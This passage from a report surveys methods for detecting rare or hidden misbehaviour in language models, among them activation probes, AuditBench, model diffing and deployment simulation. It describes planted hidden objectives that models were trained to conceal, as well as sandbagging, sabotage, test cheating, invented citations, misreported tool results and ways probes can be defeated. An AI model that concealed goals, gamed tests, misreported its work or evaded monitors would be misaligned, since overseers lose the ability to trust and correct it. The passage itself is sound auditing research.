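Even if each neuron were easy to interpret, an inspector would still have many to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a Qwen model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A 500-token reply from the largest model would therefore involve about 143 million neuron activations. That is too many for a person to check, so the inspector needs software to identify the ones that matter.

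Anthropic has developed tools that describe activations in words instead of lists of units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in ordinary language and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A close match between the original and rebuilt activations means that the description carries information about the original, but not that every statement in it is true. The training does not directly reward truth, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

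Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out words that an activation in a middle layer represents. It estimates the effect of small changes to the activation and averages the estimates over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readouts. The new version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But because the lens depends on an average over common states, it may be less accurate in unusual ones.

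### States that the data never produced

These tools were mostly developed and checked on samples of text, and a sample can miss a rare state just as a test set can miss a rare failure. Suppose an internal state occurs once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. A sample of 10 billion tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. In that case, an autoencoder trained on activations from the sample gets no training signal to learn a unit for the state, and a person reading the sample's strongest examples for a neuron will not see it.

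Even if the state appears, the autoencoder may not capture it. Suppose that leaving out any feature adds 1 to the error on each token where the feature is present. Leaving out a feature that occurs in one of every thousand tokens then raises the average error by 0.001. If the feature occurs in one of every ten million tokens, the increase is 0.0000001, which is 10,000 times smaller. An autoencoder with a limited number of units will therefore tend to use them for common features, and a low average error is weak evidence that it has captured the rare ones.

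The same objection applies to the finding that most neuron activations can be switched off with little increase in the model's average error. The model could lose a behaviour that affects one token in ten million without visibly changing that average. *The Ball and the Box* gives an extreme mathematical example, in which a layer gets fewer than one in 10^21 of its individual computations wrong on average and still fails on most inputs. It also notes that a guarantee based on random inputs applies to typical use.

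In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the writer testingthewaters applies this objection to Goodfire's results and asks which texts they came from. The writer proposes further tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. If descriptions of neurons predict a model's behaviour on such texts, that would be much better evidence about rare failures than correct predictions on ordinary text.

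In a Goodfire experiment, Tigges and colleagues gave a language model the description of a neuron and had it write text to activate that neuron. Some of the texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A tester can therefore reach internal states that a very large sample does not contain. However, the search starts from a description, so it may miss a role that the description leaves out. For example, Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role connected with tornadoes, and a description based on the common role would not lead a tester to the rare one.

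A probe has a related problem, because training one, like measuring its accuracy, normally requires examples of the state it should detect.

### A probe that needed no examples of the trigger

A 2024 result suggests that a probe can sometimes be built without examples of the failure it detects. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that several of them had earlier helped train to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded a model's activations for a short exchange in which it is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Subtracting one activation from the other gave a direction in activation space that distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, even though the researchers had used no triggered prompts to find it.

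The probe can detect the unsafe state only when a prompt triggers it. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the probe flags nothing and the tester learns nothing new. The probe is much more useful for monitoring during deployment, where it could flag the first user prompt that happens to contain the trigger, even if the reply looks harmless.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal might be clear because of how the triggers were planted. A model deliberately trained to switch between two behaviours may represent the switch unusually clearly, and an accidental fault might be harder to see. A model may also have no internal sign of "danger" when it makes an honest mistake, such as one based on a wrong belief about an emoji.

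Later work has shown that an adversary can defeat such a probe by optimising the model against that particular probe until it no longer works. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) cites these attacks and tests whether a probe can fail even when nobody has trained the model to fool it.

### Models that refuse until someone changes an activation

Jiang and colleagues made modified copies of three small, safety-trained open models. Each copy refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies when someone adds a particular vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector is only 6% as long as a typical activation, and adding it to the original models has little effect.

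They compared the copies with the originals in two ways. Some checks only observed the models. These included direct harmful requests, known jailbreaks, harmless questions and a probe that Jiang and colleagues had trained on the original model to distinguish refusals from harmful replies. Other checks intervened in the models. For example, a program searched for a small change to the activations that would make the model comply. The change could be as large as the built-in vector, but the program was not given that vector's direction.

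| Model | Harmful replies to direct requests: original | Modified copy | Harmful replies after a targeted internal change: original | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

When tested only with direct requests, the modified copies look at least as safe as the originals. Jailbreak tests did not consistently expose the difference either, since jailbreaks worked better on the Llama copy than on its original but worse on the Gemma copy. The probe separated refusals from harmful replies equally well in the originals and the copies. The copies were not simply fragile, since random changes of the same size produced harmful replies to at most 12% of prompts.

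The probe failed because it judged only whether the reply was a refusal, using activations averaged over the reply. The modified copy did refuse, so the probe's judgement was correct. The difference was in the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the reply, which the probe did not read. In the middle layers at that point, the copies resembled a third version of each model that Jiang and colleagues had openly trained to be harmful. When the researchers transferred the copies' activations from the prompt into the original models, harmful replies rose from 0% to 17% for Gemma, from 2% to 55% for Llama and from 13% to 43% for Qwen.

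The activations therefore did contain evidence of the hidden weakness. A probe trained on the right position might have found it, but an auditor would need something like the openly harmful version for comparison to know what to look for. The experiment shows only that one reasonable probe can miss such a weakness.

An auditor may also find the results of interventions hard to interpret. The original Qwen model complied with 48% of requests after the targeted change, and the modified Gemma copy complied with 54%. Someone who received only one of these models could not tell from its percentage whether it had been tampered with. Jiang and colleagues could make the comparison because they had the original of each modified copy. The program also needed a target, which was to make the model begin its reply with a phrase like "Sure, here is how to". A tester who doesn't know the hidden behaviour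 can't set such a target.

A weakness that appears only when someone edits activations matters most for models with public weights, because users of a closed chatbot can't edit its activations. The weakness may also make a model easier to attack through text. When a program searched for 20 tokens to add to a request, the modified Llama complied with 52% of 25 harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on only one of the three models and do not claim that prompting alone is enough to exploit the weakness.

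The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such models. Jiang and colleagues built theirs on purpose and call them an existence proof. They also applied the interventions to four released models with safety training and 7 to 9 billion weights, and none showed a large effect. The clearest sign of an effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push. Four models are far too few to estimate prevalence. Even if they were a random sample and none had the weakness, the share of released models with it could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

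### Predicting which concepts a model will fail to combine

Inspecting a model can also help testers decide which prompts to try. As in the clock example, features with similar arrows can interfere when they occur together. In *Lossy Superposition*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, Lu and colleagues measure the arrows for individual concepts and use the angles between them to predict which combinations will cause errors, before the model receives any prompt containing those combinations.

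For a set of *k* features, they take each feature in turn, add up |cos(angle)| between it and every other feature in the set, and divide by *k*. The interference score is the largest result. For two features, it is simply half of |cos(angle)|:

| Angle between two features | Interference score |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0 |
| 120 degrees | 0.25 |
| 10 degrees | 0.49 |

Lu and colleagues first trained small models on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". The models saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands in training. The researchers got an arrow for "jump" by averaging the activations at that word over many commands. They then ranked the test commands by interference score. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest scores and rose almost steadily as the researchers included commands with lower scores. For every model, the ranking predicted errors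 better than a guess based on that model's overall error rate.

They then tested language models on questions that require two facts in sequence and on facts in several languages. For "the capital of Spain" asked in Spanish, they took the fact's arrow from the English question and a set of directions for Spanish from other Spanish texts. In both tasks, the models were more accurate when the two parts overlapped less.

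With 1,000 facts and 50 languages there are 50,000 combinations, but a tester could rank them all by interference after measuring only 1,050 concepts. Covering arrays reduce the number of tests but treat all pairs as equally likely to fail. A tester could use both methods, with the ranking showing which pairs to test first.

Lu and colleagues used the model's answers on 10% of the examples to choose which layer to measure, so the predictions were not fully independent of those answers. They also had to subtract the average activation for each broad type of prompt, because the raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt rather than the concept. The results are also only correlations. A model that has seen little text about a subject might both represent it poorly and answer questions about it wrongly, in which case the overlap would be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause, though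 still useful for choosing tests.

The total amount of superposition in a layer seems to be a less straightforward guide. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many dimensions a layer would need to represent its features without interference. Training models to resist small changes in their inputs reduced superposition when the task was hard for the size of the network, but the number of features could grow when the task was easy. If superposition made models vulnerable to such changes, this training should always reduce it.

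Lu and colleagues' method can rank only combinations of concepts that a tester has thought to list, such as Welsh and medicine, so it can't rank a code word that nobody knows about. A planted trigger also need not involve interference, since the model may combine the code word and the bad behaviour exactly as it was trained to. The evidence so far covers wrong answers, which are easy to check, but not harmful behaviour.

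### What interpretability researchers now aim for

Several leading researchers no longer treat a full account of a model's workings as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and gave an example in which adding a simple direction to a model's activations worked better than more complicated methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

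Cammarata concludes from the work on neurons that the outlook may be far better than researchers had feared, which is nearly the opposite of Nanda's view. The two positions are partly compatible, because Nanda doubts that anyone will understand a model well enough to rely on that understanding, while Cammarata mainly argues that its parts can be understood. A developer who wants to rule out a rare failure needs the understanding that Nanda doubts anyone will reach, because a single unexplained part could cause the failure. Cammarata's audit left 2 to 4% of neuron poles unexplained, which would be 20,000 to 40,000 out of a million.

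Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will favour tools that score well over tools that explain anything. The 2026 forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the explanation may be invented. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that before Newton's or Darwin's theories existed, nobody could have predicted how they would change the world. These arguments concern how to direct research over many years, and they don't give a developer a better way to check a model that is about to be released.

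Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words.

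Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers more urgently need monitors that read activations directly. Such monitors can be useful even if developers don't fully understand the model, but developers still have to show that each one works on the kind of failure it is meant to catch.

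## Audits of models with deliberately planted behaviours

Nobody can tell how many problems an audit of a released model missed, because nobody knows how many the model had. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and check whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

Software testers have long planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If an audit finds 8 of 10 planted behaviours and 12 natural ones, its 80% success rate suggests the model has about 12/0.8 = 15 natural ones, 3 of them still hidden. This estimate is right only if planted behaviours are as easy to find as natural ones, which is the most doubtful assumption in this kind of research.

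### A hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game for human auditors. The game is based on how developers train chatbots. A second AI model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's replies by imitating human ratings, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes.

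The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

1. They gave it documents, written by a language model, that described the 52 mistakes as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes.
3. They trained it never to reveal why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the five mistakes that were only described in its training text. Since the 52 behaviours have nothing else in common, the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

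Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model. After exploring it freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had none, failed.

The teams catalogued odd replies and asked the model to rate its own character. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. They also tried prefilling, writing the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. The model sometimes added that it should not mention reward models. But the winners succeeded mainly by finding the few training documents about the 52 mistakes, which let them read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

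The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic then found the documents equally well by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, so finding them did not require the model's activations.

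The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular reply. Searching the training data for texts similar to the chocolate omelette recipe only turns up more recipes. But features for reward-model mistakes are active while the model writes the recipe, and the researchers showed that these features cause the chocolate to appear by switching them on and off.

The training data therefore seems to have helped the teams more than the model's internals did. Four teams are too few to settle this, especially since their access to the model also varied. Anthropic warns that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

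### The same objective in another model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but a simpler method for the later training.

Two techniques sometimes led the original model to reveal information about the reward-model mistakes. Asking it to write the user's next message instead of its own reply did so in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the Llama version.

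An autoencoder trained on the original Llama still had a feature that was active when the new model exploited several different mistakes and when it read the documents about them. The feature also responds to chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor who did not already know the answer might have ignored it, but nobody ran a blind audit to test this.

### Automated investigators

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave its original game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and read autoencoder features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main fault was sticking to an early hypothesis. When another program ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

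If the runs were independent, just four of them would contain at least one success with probability

1 − 0.87^4 = 43%,

and ten would do so with probability 75%. Pooling many runs and still reaching only 42% suggests that the runs often made the same mistakes, or that the pooling program did not always recognise the right answer. Both rates may also be too optimistic for a new game, because the researchers used this one while developing the agent.

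In one winning run that Anthropic published, an auditing agent spent about 100 turns talking to the model and cataloguing odd behaviours. It searched the training data at turns 126 to 130, but was still testing alternative hypotheses at turn 530 and checking further subjects at turn 780. A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours planted in test models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

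Auditing is easier when the model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. With so few models the result is imprecise, since a procedure that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

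### AuditBench

Testing an audit on a single planted objective shows little about how well it works on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. All are based on Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

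The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. The researchers planted a behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They taught concealment either by training the model on replies from which they had removed any confession, or by using a stricter method called KTO, which also shows the model confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement of AuditBench that, without concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

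The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct. With 16 runs for each combination of the 56 models and 13 set-ups, the full experiment comes to 11,648 runs.

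| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from the automated auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

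In text completion, the model continues plain text that isn't formatted as a chat. In the "varied" versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 different prompts, and the investigator receives all the results at once. These tools use only inputs and outputs, yet they outperformed every tool that used activations.

The figures differ slightly from those in the March announcement, which gave about 37% for chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had taught models to write the user's turn after their own. They retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

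Varied text completion succeeded in 58% of runs on average, but on document-trained models it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. Its success rate on conversation-trained models must therefore have been only about 31%. A likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on documents about PRISM-4's odd habits tends to reproduce them when it continues a text. On conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better.

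The effect of white-box tools also depended on the training method. The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

Tools that use activations helped most with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. In the document-trained version with milder concealment, chat alone found this behaviour in one of 16 runs and autoencoder features found it in eight. Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, found it in 14. The announcement listed 0% for chat and 88% for oracles. The difference between chat and oracles is far too large to be chance, but varied prefilling and varied text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without using activations.

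*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a white-box method that trains a small set of additional weights to make a model report behaviours it has learned. The paper reports that this method outperformed all the earlier white-box and black-box methods on AuditBench.

### A model that changed for one company's researchers

One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to users who work as researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. A plausible reason is that the tools that describe activations used 50 general prompts. If no user in those prompts claimed to work at Anthropic, the internal state behind the behaviour may never have arisen.

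By asking the model to write varied user messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both versions had the milder concealment training. The model often wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then compared the model's replies to people from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

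This result is encouraging for finding rare triggers, because the model produced the trigger itself. But it did so because its training had included many texts about Anthropic researchers. The trigger for an accidental failure may be rare in the training data. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice in Welsh may have seen very little Welsh medical text, and would then seldom write any when asked to imitate a user.

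### Why useful evidence did not always lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by having a language model judge whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The investigator often left a good tool unused or used it poorly. It never tried simple text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. The varied versions worked better partly because they did this work for the investigator.

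Other tools distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. With Petri, 41 of 64 runs found a model's excessive deference to users, up from 17, but only 37 found a bias towards animal welfare, down from 60. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

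The investigator did not always form the right hypothesis, even with relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. One of its autoencoder features represented the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which the investigator mistook for sycophancy.

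The gap partly reflects the limits of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger investigator might use the same evidence better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how researchers package a tool to matter less as agents improve. For now, how well a tool performs when tested on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help an audit.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

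Developers usually have an earlier version of a model, so they can also look for unexpected behaviours by comparing the two versions. This is called model diffing, and it does not require the auditor to know in advance what has changed.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both versions the same ordinary web text and compare their scores for each possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the change is

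Δ(v, x) = new model's score − old model's score.

At each position in the text, the program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears across the lists. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, the lists contain three million entries. If the entries were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would appear about 23 times. A token that appears thousands of times probably reflects something the new model has learned, even if the token's probability is still too low for the model to write it.

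Kocher and colleagues applied this method to the Llama version of Anthropic's auditing game. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the game's 52 invented mistakes. For at least a third of the mistakes, related tokens appeared near the top of the list, although the comparison used no prompts designed to reveal them. Spanish and multilingual texts also produced colour names, which fit a mistake about colour words in Spanish replies. The choice of text therefore still matters, much as the choice of prompts does in an ordinary test.

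Such tokens are only clues. An auditor who saw "chocolate" might think to ask for recipes, but the researchers could match it to a planted behaviour because they had a list of the planted behaviours. Diff Mining also worked when the training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as text about the planted subject. A real update to a chatbot changes many things at once, so an unwanted change may be much harder to find.

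Other comparisons use different evidence:

- *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, isolates the strongest direction in the change to a model's weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports large improvements on AuditBench's document-trained models but results near the baseline on the conversation-trained ones.
- Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing the differences between two models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.
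- In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of a weight change. It found most hidden rules of one type, called redirects, but missed most other types.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models and found features that nobody had planted, including one in a Qwen model for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

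Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a fault they share equally, so it may miss a failure that arose during the earliest training, before either version existed.

### Testing how quickly a model learns a behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can try to teach it to the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it in hidden form. They train a copy of the model on a few hundred examples while allowing only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights to change. They then calculate

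R = score after training a small share / score after training all of them,

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. If training 5% of the weights gives a score of 32 and training all of them gives 50, R is 0.64. The share has to be small because a model without the hidden behaviour also learns it when all the weights can change. If the share is too small, neither model learns anything.

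Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours in models, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appear only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the replies. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from normal ones, but training 5% of the weights could, even though the training examples did not contain the trigger. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, but the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour relatively clearly.

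They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Through a large search over prompts, other researchers had discovered that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. At 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Part of the difference may arise because safety training specifically discourages the other two. A comparison of different models is more convincing. Gemma 3 27B, which can express distress in long conversations, learned to do so from a smaller share of its weights than two models without that tendency.

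Limited-parameter finetuning doesn't reveal what triggers a hidden behaviour, and it only works if the auditor already has examples of the suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### How far the success rates apply to real models

AuditBench counts one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a success, which is generous. This is reasonable if the auditor can test each guess afterwards, since checking ten specific suspicions is much easier than searching for an unknown behaviour. But an investigator might guess some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and deference, without talking to the model at all. Lucky guesses can occur with or without a tool, so the improvement from adding one is more informative than the success rate itself.

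All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the investigator has that information. The investigator would list ten suspicions about a harmless model too, so the experiment doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Some guesses that count as wrong may describe real faults that Llama had before the researchers trained it.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. They may also be harder to find, because researchers trained these models to deny them, which isn't the case for most accidental faults. Success depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over tools, it ranged from 51.3% on models trained on documents with milder concealment to 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which version best resembles future models,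 and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

How hard a planted behaviour is to detect also depends on its type. Kocher and colleagues describe another game, in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, whereas calling all five normal would have been right for three. A model that conceals an ability gives wrong answers that look much like those of a model that lacks the ability.

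None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is very rare once its context arises. Most depend on one easily named condition, such as the user's employer or a request for citations, and the researchers confirmed each behaviour with only 50 conversations designed to bring it out. A behaviour that appeared in one of 10,000 such conversations would have a 99.5% chance of not appearing in those 50. AuditBench therefore tests whether an investigator can find the right context, but not whether they can find a failure that is rare even in that context.

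## Rare failures observed in real use

Tests with planted behaviours show what auditors can find, but not which failures ordinary training produces or how often users run into them. Companies with popular chatbots can study both directly, because they have records of what people asked earlier models and can watch what newer ones do.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Just before a release, a developer has a new model that no user has tried and a large stock of conversations with the old one. Deployment Simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, uses those conversations to test the new model:

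1. A program picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Auditing software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, decides whether the reply shows it. The share of replies that do is the forecast.
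5. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

In the earlier formula for *e*, the replay takes the failure probabilities, q(x), from the new model and the mix of prompts, p(x), from real use of the old one, so nobody has to guess which prompts will matter. The replayed conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conversations from conventional evaluations.

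The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files.

### Forecasts for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 unwanted behaviours. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The table gives seven of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

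| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help concerning self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
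| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers 20 behaviours, the most common of which occurred in only about one reply in 310. Its most impressive forecast concerns the results of tools, where the rate more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The median error over all its forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

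The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Chance can't explain the error, because 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases at the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and about 70 at the real rate.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use, but theirs did not. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the mismatch came mainly from their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected it.

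### Whether a behaviour will become more or less common

For a release decision, whether a rate rises or falls may matter more than its exact value. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, across nine kinds of forbidden content and three launches. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

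Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to any of these prompts, so they predicted no change, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The absence of failures in this test was therefore a poor guide to a rare failure in use. The simulation's success on extremism may be partly luck, because its estimates for successive models differed by only 0.5 to 0.6 per 100,000, or about one reply in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts score seven out of ten.

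The 13 cases also exclude the ones where little changed, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

The simulation predicted rates about as well as a simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation therefore seems useful for detecting that a rate will change, but it adds errors when rates stay the same.

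The audit in the third step has had one success. Williams and colleagues simulated the launch of GPT-5.1 after the fact, and the audit found calculator hacking, which that model had introduced. The older model's replies contained no calculator hacking, so old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. But this fault was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. It is also the only new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

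### Why the method stops at about one failure in 200,000 messages

OpenAI writes that in these experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This is because Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a failure that rare would appear once per sample on average. The chance that it wouldn't appear at all is (1 − e)^m, or 37%, where e is the failure rate and m is the sample size. A failure would have to occur about once in 67,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and a single case would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

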